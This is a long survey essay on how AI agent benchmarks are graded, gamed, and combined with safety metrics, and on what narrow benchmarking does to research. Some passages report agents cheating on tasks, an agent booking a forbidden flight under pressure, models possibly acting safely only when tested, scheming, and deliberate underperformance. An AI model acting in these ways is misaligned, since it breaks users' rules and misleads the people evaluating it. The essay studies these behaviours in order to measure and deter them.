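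A repair can also block one route to an answer and leave another open, as Luo and colleagues found in one of their case studies. They now have new agents attempt each repaired task, then review every attempt that passes. They also check that legitimate solutions still work, since a repair that makes a task impossible would penalise good agents. No agent reached the protected information after the final repairs, but they tested this in only three case studies.

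Telling agents not to cheat takes much less work. In preliminary experiments for *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), agents rarely cheated when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. A benchmark could add such an instruction, though an agent could still ignore it.

### Reading the logs

Log review can catch shortcuts that designers missed, but the evidence is often hard to find. *Aligning Autoresearch* collects 169 research logs that contain cheating. The median log has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is the cheating. The researchers inserted the cheating into 128 of the logs, so natural cases may look different. Reading only the submitted code isn't enough. In one task from *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning problems, two model judges agreed on 41 cases of cheating, and the evidence for all 41 was in the run's log.

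Models can do the first check for cheating. For *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a model judge gave each of 1,300 runs a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Suppose 2% of those runs involved cheating, and a judge caught 90% of the cheating runs but also flagged 5% of the honest ones. It would flag about 23 real cases and 64 false ones, so a person would have to check each flag before anyone acted on it.

People also disagree about which passes are legitimate. When two of Luo's co-authors sorted 39 passing attempts into legitimate passes, cheating and other undeserved passes, they agreed on 31. Their automated review matched their labels on all 31, but this doesn't show how well it handles the harder cases on which they disagreed.

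### Penalties and hidden checks

An operator who finds cheating must decide how to penalise it. Scoring the attempt as zero is a weak deterrent, because the agent might have failed the task anyway. If a shortcut always passes the grader and reviewers catch it 80% of the time, it still earns 0.2 points on average, which is more than an honest attempt with a 10% chance of success. In general, if reviewers catch a shortcut with probability d and deduct L points, it earns

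(1 − d) − d × L.

Deducting one point for each confirmed case would lower the average to −0.6. Disqualifying the whole entry would be a stronger penalty, but honest developers who were wrongly accused would then lose their entire score.

Kapoor and colleagues removed a scaffold from HAL's results after finding in the logs that the examples in its prompt included actual TAU-bench tasks. The scaffold came from the benchmark's official code, so anyone who ran it could have gained points without knowing why. They discovered the problem only after paying for the runs, which is a good reason to review a few logs before starting a large evaluation.

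Hidden tests make it harder to write code that only satisfies the visible ones. They don't help when an agent copies the official fix, since a correct fix also passes hidden tests. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) instead plants known shortcuts in Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, so a program can detect when an agent uses one. This measures cheating more reliably than a model judge does, but only for the planted shortcuts.

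## Counting safety together with success

An agent can complete a task exactly as the grader requires and still do harm along the way. A metric that counts only successes gives full marks to a shopping agent that buys the right product but ignores an instruction to ask before paying. If two agents fail to buy the product, it gives both zero, even if one tells the user that it can't find the product and the other sends the user's credit card number to a fraudulent site. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes an entire branch of a project both count as failures.

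### Breaking a rule to reach the goal

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) tested what agents do when following a rule prevents them from reaching their goal. They adapted three existing benchmarks and added a medical scenario. In one travel task, the user must reach Tokyo by 9 a.m., but the agent may not book flights and the fastest train arrives five hours late. The right response is to explain that the task is impossible. After checking every train, one agent decided to book a flight "as an exception". When the task was worded without urgency, the agent refused.

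The rule-following score was the average share of applicable rules that an agent met at each step. A run could count as a goal success even if the agent broke rules, and justified refusals of impossible tasks also counted.

| Model | Rule-following, low pressure | Rule-following, high pressure | Goal success, low pressure | Goal success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
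| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |

All five models followed fewer rules under pressure, but success rose for only two of them, GPT-4o by 8 points and Llama by 2. This weakens Jiang and Tang's conclusion that agents trade safety for success. GPT-4o's rule-following fell by 17 points, yet a leaderboard that measured only success would record an improvement.

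They also tried a remedy that kept urgent messages and failed attempts away from the part of the agent that plans. Under high pressure, this raised Gemini's rule-following by 9 points and its success by 3.5. GPT-4o's rule-following rose by less than 2 points, but its success fell from 69.0% to 63.2%. A developer judged only on success would keep the remedy for Gemini and drop it for GPT-4o.

### Four ways to count a broken rule

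Suppose agent A succeeds in 80% of its runs and breaks a rule in 30%, and does both in 25%. Agent B succeeds in 65% of its runs and breaks a rule in 5%, and it succeeds in every run where it breaks a rule.

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds and follows the rules | 55% | 60% |
| Succeeds but breaks a rule | 25% | 5% |
| Fails and breaks a rule | 5% | 0% |
| Fails but follows the rules | 15% | 35% |

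A leads by 15 points on success alone. A benchmark that counts violations can do so in four ways, and each rewards different work.

| Design | Agent A | Agent B | Work it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only (share of runs with a violation) | 30% | 5% | refusing more often, even when a request is harmless |
| Separate scores for success and violations | 80% and 30% | 65% and 5% | whichever score customers and reviewers look at |
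| Weighted sum (success − w × violations) | 80 − 30w | 65 − 5w | whichever score is cheaper to improve at that weight |
| Success only when no rule is broken | 55% | 60% | following rules on tasks the agent can already do |

On the weighted sum, B leads when 65 − 5w > 80 − 30w, or w > 0.6. For example, A leads by 65 to 62.5 at w = 0.5, while B leads by 60 to 50 at w = 1.

An agent that does nothing gets a perfect score under the safety-only design and zero under the last two. The last design gives every failure zero, so in the shopping example, leaking a card number still scores the same as giving up. If an agent has a 2% chance of succeeding within the rules on each task and a 50% chance of breaking one, trying 100 tasks earns it 2 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Under a weighted sum with w = 1, abstaining would score higher, provided the agent rarely succeeds by breaking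 a rule.

### Completion under policy

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, call the fourth design completion under policy. Write c_i = 1 if the agent completes task i, and g_i = 1 if it breaks no rule while doing so, with zero otherwise. For N tasks,

completion under policy = (c_1 × g_1 + c_2 × g_2 + … + c_N × g_N) / N.

Levy and colleagues' benchmark has 375 tasks in three business applications. It also has 3,057 rules, such as asking before deleting a customer record or never inventing a missing bank account number. The agents see the rules at every step. Levy and colleagues tested three agents, all built on GPT-4o.

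| Agent | Completion | Completion under policy | Share of completions that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% | about 41% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | about 42% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | about 20% |

The average fell from 24.3% for raw completion to 15.0% for completion under policy. The three agents kept the same order, but AgentWorkflowMemory's lead over WebVoyager shrank from 21 points to 10. Completion under policy was 18.2% on tasks with one rule and 7.1% on those with the most rules. Raw completion hardly changed, so it is unlikely that the tasks with more rules were simply harder.

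A task counts as a success in these figures if any of three attempts succeeds. This lenient standard is reasonable for measuring ability, but a later success does not undo a rule violation on an earlier attempt. When Levy and colleagues required all three attempts to succeed within the rules, AgentWorkflowMemory's score fell from 20% to 5%.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) applied a stricter version to tau-bench's customer-service conversations. A success counted only if the agent also passed six checks. It had to obey the company's policy, describe that policy correctly, report data accurately, do what it claimed to have done, respect the customer's preferences and answer every question.

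| Model | Shop: success | Shop: success with all checks passed | Airline: success | Airline: success with all checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

The ranking does change here. Mistral beats Kimi by 7 points on the shop tasks under the ordinary metric but loses by 11 under the stricter one. Developers can also use the checks to see what to fix. On the airline tasks, GPT-5's most common fault was taking actions the policy prohibited, while Mistral's was misreporting data such as refunds and flight details.

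GPT-5 also judged the conversations for these checks, including its own. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline successes that it had flagged and confirmed violations in about 94% of them. The review doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed, or whether it missed more in its own conversations.

### What 40 safety benchmarks measure

Joint metrics like these are rare. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classifies 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. Of these, 24 measure only safety, 12 report safety and usefulness separately, 3 combine them in one metric, and 1 tests whether agents refuse harmless requests. The 24 safety-only benchmarks can't distinguish a careful agent from one that refuses everything. Only 2 of the 40 give more weight to more serious harm.

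Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. They got 0.10 and concluded there was no evidence of agreement. For example, Grok 4.20 had the worst score on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, but the best on AgentDojo, which tests whether they obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read.

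Two features of the data weaken this result. On InjecAgent, which also tests hidden instructions, 10 of the 12 models had an attack success rate of zero, so the benchmark barely ranks the models. Three of those ten, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, have a reported attack success rate of 100% on AgentDojo. The attacks differ, but a contrast this extreme should be checked for a scoring error, such as a reversed scale. Four unrelated rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average, so 0.10 is less agreement than chance would normally produce. Reversing the AgentDojo column would also turn the strongest disagreement between any two benchmarks (a correlation of −0.53) into an equally strong agreement.

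In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with better data. They ran the official code of four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Three of the benchmarks had results for the same 18 models. Higher scores in the table are safer. The R-Judge column shows the share of harmless records of agent runs that a model correctly judged harmless.

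| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Each of the first three models is the safest of the 18 on one benchmark, and Llama-3.1-8B is also the worst on R-Judge. Rankings can differ this much even if every benchmark is valid, because recognising danger in a record, resisting hidden instructions and refusing harmful requests are different skills. But a company that publishes only one safety score can choose the one that makes its model look safest.

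The audit also shows that comparing only a few models can easily mislead. Scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm appeared to trade off across seven models, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18. Among random sets of seven drawn from those 18, a quarter gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

R-Judge's headline metric has a problem of its own. It is the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A model that calls every record unsafe catches them all, and its warnings are correct as often as records are unsafe. If that share is π,

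F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A developer of one of those five could raise the model's score by making it call every record unsafe.

### Incompetence and capability

Llama-3.1-8B's first place on AgentHarm may have little to do with caution. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails looks as safe as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model that scored 30% on GPQA, a science exam on which guessing earns about 25%, and it may have been unable to finish many of the tasks. Similarly, fewer of WebVoyager's completions on ST-WebAgentBench broke a rule, but Levy and colleagues attribute this to the agent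 seldom getting far enough for the rules to apply.

In a study of web agents cited by Li and colleagues, up to 86% of attacks partly succeeded, but the agents often weren't capable enough to finish what the attacker wanted. The researchers call this "security by incompetence". This kind of safety disappears as agents improve. It also gives developers a poor incentive, because a more capable agent can get a lower safety score even if it is no more willing to do harm. Li and colleagues recommend comparing the safety of agents that are equally good at harmless tasks. Counting refusals separately from failed attempts would also help.

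The opposite problem occurs when a safety score rises with general ability. In Wang and colleagues' audit, R-Judge's F1 score had a rank correlation of +0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. A company could raise its F1 score by training a more knowledgeable model and present the result as progress on safety. The share of R-Judge's harmless records that models judged correctly had a correlation of only +0.16 with MMLU, so whether a benchmark rewards general ability can depend on which of its metrics is used.

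Other kinds of safety show no such pattern. One test put models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44), but the correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the test to 40 models. The strongest link they found was between AgentHarm and a separate test of harmful requests with tricks to get past a model's refusals (+0.72 after adjusting for knowledge, with an interval from +0.17 to +0.97). Both tests measure willingness to help with harm, so this is good evidence that AgentHarm measures that willingness, but not safety in general.

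### The case against a single score

One objection to merging success and safety is that someone has to choose the weights, and readers may not notice the choice. Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, built a program that rewrites scaffolds to maximise

accuracy + safety − token penalty,

where 1,000 extra tokens cost as much as one percentage point of accuracy. The formula treats a point of safety as worth exactly a point of accuracy. That may be reasonable for a chatbot that recommends films but not for one that advises patients.

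They then compared the finished scaffolds using a different formula,

joint score = accuracy × safety / ln(tokens).

Multiplying the success score by a safety score avoids choosing a weight for safety, but it lets safety answers change the scores on unrelated tasks. Mukherjee and Tanjim calculate the safety score from three sets of questions about risky requests, then multiply the score on every other task by it. For example, a scaffold gets a higher joint score on programming if it refuses to help a user with hepatitis buy alcohol. They acknowledge this problem and also publish the separate scores. Their joint scores are several times larger than the printed formula gives, so the formula probably omits a rescaling step.

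A second objection is that accuracy can offset harm. At w = 1, agent A could break rules in another 10% of its runs and keep its score by succeeding in another 10%. That is unacceptable if the violations leak card numbers. Counting only rule-abiding successes limits this trade, but it counts all violations equally. In the tau-bench study, misquoting a baggage rule lowers an agent's score as much as issuing a refund the policy forbids. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

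Developers can also postpone choosing how to weigh safety against success. *MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that runs an agent seven times on each request, changing its instructions between attempts. The search keeps every attempt on the Pareto frontier of task score, quality of the steps taken and safety risk, and applies a preference only at the end. The table shows averages over 180 travel-planning requests with the model Gemma. Risk measures how far untrusted text from tools influenced the agent.

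| Method | Task score | Safety risk | Tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.748 | 0.304 | 57,000 |
| Search with equal weights | 0.792 | 0.207 | 399,000 |
| MOAE, balanced choice | 0.844 | 0.208 | 397,000 |
| MOAE, best task score | 0.871 | 0.247 | 397,000 |
| MOAE, lowest risk | 0.650 | 0.063 | 397,000 |

The last three rows come from the same search, so a company that changes its mind about risk can pick another attempt without running the agent again. Compared with a single attempt, choosing the safest attempt cuts risk by 79% but also lowers the task score.

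The balanced choice beat the equal-weight search on task score at the same risk. However, the researchers tried only one set of weights, and the two searches also differ in how they choose which attempts to build on. Removing the stored frontier from MOAE reduced its gain in task score only from 0.096 to 0.087, so most of the gain came from other parts of the method. Each of these searches uses about seven times as many tokens as a single attempt.

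A leaderboard can show success, violations and success without violations side by side, so that readers can choose which measure to use. Li and colleagues propose a longer set of minimum reporting requirements, including a joint metric of safety and success, confidence intervals, the refusal rate on harmless tasks and harm weighted by severity.

### Release thresholds and models that suspect a test

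A company can also set a limit on violations that no amount of success can offset. With a maximum violation rate of 10%, agent B could go on sale and agent A could not, even if A succeeded every time. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing the metrics for such decisions according to where the agent will work. A threshold gives developers a strong incentive to get below the limit but no reason to go further. Strict limits also require many tests. An agent that breaks no rules in 50 runs could still have a true violation rate of nearly 6%, and it takes about 300 runs without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

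A threshold is only useful if the model behaves the same way after release. Li and colleagues warn that an agent may behave safely during an evaluation and pursue other goals once it is in use. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, all the designs above will overstate its safety, and training against such tests could reward recognising them. However, on one benchmark in their survey, more oversight sometimes increased scheming (pursuing hidden goals). Models may also hide their abilities. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites a case in which o3 considered deliberately doing badly on a capability test but then answered honestly.

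### Accuracy, cost and safety together

Few evaluations have measured accuracy, cost and safety together. Kapoor and colleagues' Pareto frontiers for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cover accuracy and cost but not safety. *MoMHa* includes all three in both its search for scaffolds and its final comparison. Mukherjee and Tanjim developed the scaffolds with Claude Haiku 4.5 and tested them on 12 models. The scaffolds averaged 53.9% accuracy on seven kinds of task, compared with 47.8% for those from an earlier search based only on accuracy. Their safety score was 0.781, compared with 0.569 for the earlier search.

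The safety score is the average of the refusal rate on dangerous requests and the rate of helping with harmless ones, so an agent that always refuses or always helps scores 0.5. The accuracy-only search produced scaffolds that scored barely higher than that. DSPy, the prompt-tuning framework, was slightly more accurate than the new scaffolds, at 54.2%, but used 2,229 tokens per question, more than three times their 672.

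This suggests that adding safety and cost to the objective need not reduce accuracy. But the objective may not have caused the whole improvement, because the new search also received written advice, including lessons from failures in the accuracy-only runs. Without the advice on safety, the safety score was 0.716, so that advice accounts for about 0.065 of the 0.212 gain. The safety test covers replies to risky requests from particular users, but not damage an agent does with its tools.

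The tau-bench study recorded both token use and rule-breaking, so its results show how safety changes the number of tokens needed for useful work. Dividing the average number of tokens per shop task by each success rate gives the tokens used per success.

| Model | Tokens per task | Tokens per success | Tokens per success with all checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71,200 | 90,000 | 123,000 |
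| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 69,600 | 114,000 | 258,000 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 89,200 | 131,000 | 558,000 |

Mistral used about 1.5 times as many tokens as GPT-5 for each ordinary success, but 4.5 times as many for each success that passed every check. A buyer would still need each model's prices to convert this into dollars. GPT-5 was the slowest, taking about two minutes per shop task compared with half a minute for the other two models, so a customer waiting for an answer might prefer one of those.

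## What narrow evaluation does to the field, and the case for benchmarks

A benchmark with sound grading, cost accounting and safety rules can still do harm if too much research depends on it. Critics say that machine learning researchers concentrate on a few tests, neglect most kinds of work and claim more than the tests measure, and that small groups can't afford to compete. Defenders, who often cite the same history as the critics, reply that competition on shared tests produced much of the field's progress.

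### Concentration on a few datasets

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied which datasets 26,691 papers used across 133 types of task, such as face recognition. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If x_i is the number of times papers used dataset i, and there are n datasets,

G = (sum of |x_i − x_j| over all i and j) / (2n × total uses),

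multiplied by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median type of task had a coefficient of 0.60. Ten datasets would give that figure if researchers used one of them 64 times and the other nine 4 times each.

After adjusting for the size and age of each research community, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The trend was weaker in natural language processing, the field closest to language-model agents. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

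The newer *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) attributes 83% of language-model benchmarks to three countries. It gives a Gini coefficient of 0.89 for institutions' influence, based on citations and on how many programmers bookmarked the code. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.60, which describes papers' choice of datasets. The researchers also used a language model to identify authors' institutions and did not merge different spellings of the same name.

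Benchmark use can have a high Gini coefficient even when a field has no common test. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.51 for research on general-purpose models for satellite images and similar data, yet evaluation in that field is fragmented. The 152 papers covered used 401 benchmarks, the three most popular benchmarks made up only 10.6% of evaluations, and 35% of the papers used none of the top ten. With so little overlap, nobody can tell which method works best, so some concentration is useful.

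Whether concentration narrows the ideas researchers pursue is harder to establish. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that it did. By their account, the US government promoted benchmarks after AI funding collapsed in the 1980s, and the new system rewarded predictive accuracy over qualities such as explainability and efficiency, which eventually led to a "monoculture" of ever-larger deep learning models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), which reviews this argument, lists boosting, Bayesian networks and support vector machines among the approaches that faded after about 2014.

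Those approaches may also have faded because deep learning worked better. Koch and Peterson themselves credit its rise to large datasets and advances in computing, which arrived in the same years. Their history ends in 2021, before most work on language-model agents.

### Programming and other work

The evidence of narrowness in agent research is more direct. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used GPT-5 to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to the occupations in a US government database. Human annotators checked 90 tasks and agreed with the model about 90% of the time. The benchmark tasks were heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical jobs, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields that rely on computers had very few.

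| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The count gives every example equal weight, so small benchmarks barely affect the percentages in the table, even when they span many kinds of work. GDPval has only 220 professional tasks but touches 47.8% of the broad fields of work, while SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks and touches 13.0%. Employment is also an imperfect target, since better software helps people in other jobs. Even with these allowances, 0.3% for legal work is very low.

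Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to convenience, because programming tasks are easy to state and check. Interviews in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) support this explanation. Developers of coding agents could run tests immediately, while a team building an insurance agent learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

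Some newer benchmarks cover more occupations, including GDPval, which uses expert graders, and the Remote Labor Index, which tests complete freelance-style projects. *JobBench* (2026) criticizes both for choosing tasks mainly for their economic value. Designers could instead start from the work that people want to hand over, which an earlier survey of more than 1,500 US workers recorded. The two approaches would reward developers for automating different jobs.

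Agents are used beyond programming despite narrow benchmarks. In Pan and colleagues' survey of deployed systems, 48% served technology, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services, with some serving several fields. The benchmarks provide little information about how well agents do most of this work.

### What a score is taken to mean

A benchmark has construct validity if its scores support claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers.

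That example comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), for which 29 experts reviewed 445 papers introducing language-model benchmarks. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but about half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

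These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also records only what papers reported, and a benchmark can measure something well even if its designers never argued that it does.

Agent benchmarks often have more realistic tasks, but they can still fail to measure what they claim to. In METR's study, maintainers rejected many patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Bean and colleagues warn that such failures can misdirect research, though their review doesn't measure how often this has happened.

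### Who can afford the tests

Shared benchmarks used to help small groups, because a rich institution paid to collect the data and anyone could then use it. Koch and colleagues list this among the advantages of benchmarking. This advantage is smaller for agents, which are expensive to test even when the tasks are free.

*EarlyEval* (September 2026) estimated that one pass through SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars for a leading model. Hugging Face estimates that one run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 research papers, costs $9,500, so running six models three times each would cost $171,000. Repeating the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's $40,000 evaluation eight times would cost about $320,000. OpenAI released a version of PaperBench for groups that could not afford the full one. It costs about $4,200 but never runs the agent's code, so it can't show whether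 the results replicate.

There is no good count of how many groups these costs exclude. One researcher told Sadeghi and colleagues that reviewers had asked why a paper did not use larger models, which the university could not afford to run. If this is common, small groups will move to cheaper topics or leave evaluation to the companies that build the models.

Testing on fewer tasks would reduce the cost of evaluation. If a share p of past attempts at a task succeeded, two random attempts have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when p is 0.5 but under 10% when p is 0.95, so tasks of medium difficulty are the most useful for telling agents apart. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) kept only tasks with past success rates of 30% to 70%, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the rankings. If the tasks cost about the same, removing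 that many would cut the cost of a $40,000 evaluation to between $12,000 and $22,400.

That is a modest saving compared with the 100- to 200-fold reductions that Hugging Face reports for tests without agents. The method also requires results from earlier agents, so it can't make a new benchmark cheaper at launch. *EarlyEval* instead predicts the outcome of a run and stops the run early.

### How fast benchmarks wear out

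The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version by September 2026. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the test changed, but a score that high leaves little room to measure further progress.

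Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this problem in 60 text-based benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its leading models are too close to tell apart and near the highest score anyone has reached. With s_1 and s_5 as the best and fifth-best scores,

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (s_1 − s_5) / standard error of the difference.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, but the count depends heavily on one setting. To stop very large tests from dominating, the researchers calculated the standard error as if a test with n questions had only √n questions. If the best model scores 96% on 500 questions and the fifth-best scores 92%, the index is 0.73, which counts as high. When calculated with all 500 questions, it falls below 0.001. When the researchers used full test sizes for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed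 in the same category, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little.

Akhtar and colleagues also report that larger tests are less saturated, but this result is partly built into the formula for saturation. Saturation was more common among benchmarks over five years old (54.5%) than among those under two (42.9%), but the trend was not statistically significant. They found no benefit from keeping test data private, but their sample had only four private benchmarks, too few to rule out a benefit.

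Saturation is good news if models have mastered the task. It does harm when developers keep competing over differences that are mostly noise, or when replacement benchmarks cost too much to build. One possible solution is to add harder examples as models improve, but *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a mathematical proof that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

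### What shared tests have achieved

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) attributes the spread of benchmarks partly to DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had the money and authority to make researchers work on common tasks with a common measure of success. Even Koch and Peterson, who criticise the resulting monoculture, conclude that AI's most dramatic progress was largely due to this change.

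Public scores can also help an unpopular idea gain acceptance. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma until it produced striking results on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. He thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without such benchmarks. This is one expert's guess about what would have happened, but it complicates the monoculture argument, because researchers first used the tests that later favoured deep learning to win it a hearing that peer reviewers might have refused.

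Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute, writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Statisticians recommended locking test data away, but machine learning researchers put it on the internet and competed on it for years. One would expect this to produce models that worked on those examples and little else.

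Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether ImageNet classifiers generalize to new images in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected new images by following the original procedure as closely as possible, then ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Gains on the old images also came with somewhat larger gains on the new ones. The original scores therefore overstated accuracy on new images, but they were still a good guide to which models were better.

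### Why the rankings survived

Part of the explanation is the size of the test. Suppose developers fix k models before seeing any results, and the test has n randomly chosen items. With at least 95% probability, every model's score will then be within

√(ln(40k) / (2n))

of its true accuracy.

| Models tested | Maximum error with 50,000 items | Maximum error with 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 points | 10 points |
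| 1,000,000 | 1.3 points | 13 points |

Testing a thousand times as many models barely raises the limit, but cutting the test set to a hundredth of its size makes the limit ten times larger. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, a hundredth of the 50,000 images in the test set that Recht and colleagues studied.

Developers adjust their models after seeing test scores, which can produce much larger errors in those scores than if the models were fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt showed in *The Ladder* (2015) that a leaderboard stays accurate for longer if it reveals a new score only when a submission clearly beats the record. Competition can have a similar effect without this rule, because researchers mostly build on the current leader. Mania, Hardt and colleagues gave another reason rankings can stay accurate in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). Image models tend to make the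 same mistakes, so a test set that happens to favour one model helps its rivals about equally and has little effect on the ranking.

### Do agents' rankings hold up too?

These protections are weaker for agents. Their test sets are small, and developers often build the scaffold while looking at the test. Automated scaffold search adapts to the score of every attempt, not only to those that set a record. Agents with different scaffolds may also fail in different ways. Developers can also write instructions for particular test tasks, as STeP's did for WebArena, which nobody did to improve an ImageNet model.

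Ndzomga's results are the most encouraging evidence for agents. Across eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds, a subset of tasks predicted agents' rankings well even when the scaffolds changed, though it predicted their scores less well. This resembles the ImageNet result, but the subsets came from the same benchmarks whose rankings they predicted, so an agent tailored to WebArena would also rank highly on half of WebArena's tasks.

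A closer parallel is SWE-bench Pro, where GPT-5 narrowly led Claude Opus 4.1 on the public tasks but trailed it on the private ones. The private gap is about eight tasks, which could easily be due to chance, and two models are too few to settle the question. A proper test would rebuild an agent benchmark using its original procedure and run several dozen old agents on it with their scaffolds unchanged.

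Defenders also point out that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) that a few underlying factors explain most of the differences between language models on standard tests. If so, narrow benchmarks do less harm, since work that raises one score usually raises others. But the correlation is strongest when the models differ a lot in ability. *Position* (2026) cites research on a "benchmark lottery", in which the choice of test set often determines which method wins.

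Whether an agent's gains on one benchmark carry over to others probably depends on what was improved. A better model should help on most benchmarks, but instructions for running Django's tests will help on very few. MemToolAgent's memory, for example, helped on one set of workplace tasks but not on the other. The correlation argument therefore supports benchmarks that compare models in a fixed scaffold more strongly than it supports open leaderboards.

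### Whether practitioners rely on the scores

Narrow benchmarks would do less damage outside research if practitioners ignored them. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or in pilot projects in 2025. Fifteen evaluated their agents without a benchmark set, relying on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. The other five built their own benchmark sets. In the accompanying survey, 74% of the 31 people who answered a question about evaluation methods used human checks.

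Working without benchmarks has its own problems. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products, and 17 had little confidence that updating the model improved their product. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria.

Scores seem to matter less when people test a finished agent than when they choose a model, as in the survey of chief information officers that Ganhotra cites. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) reports interviews with 18 people at the City of Amsterdam. Many could not relate a raw score to their own work but said that seeing one would make them more inclined to pick the top-scoring model. They could then pass over a lower-scoring model that does equally well in practice and fits the city's values better.

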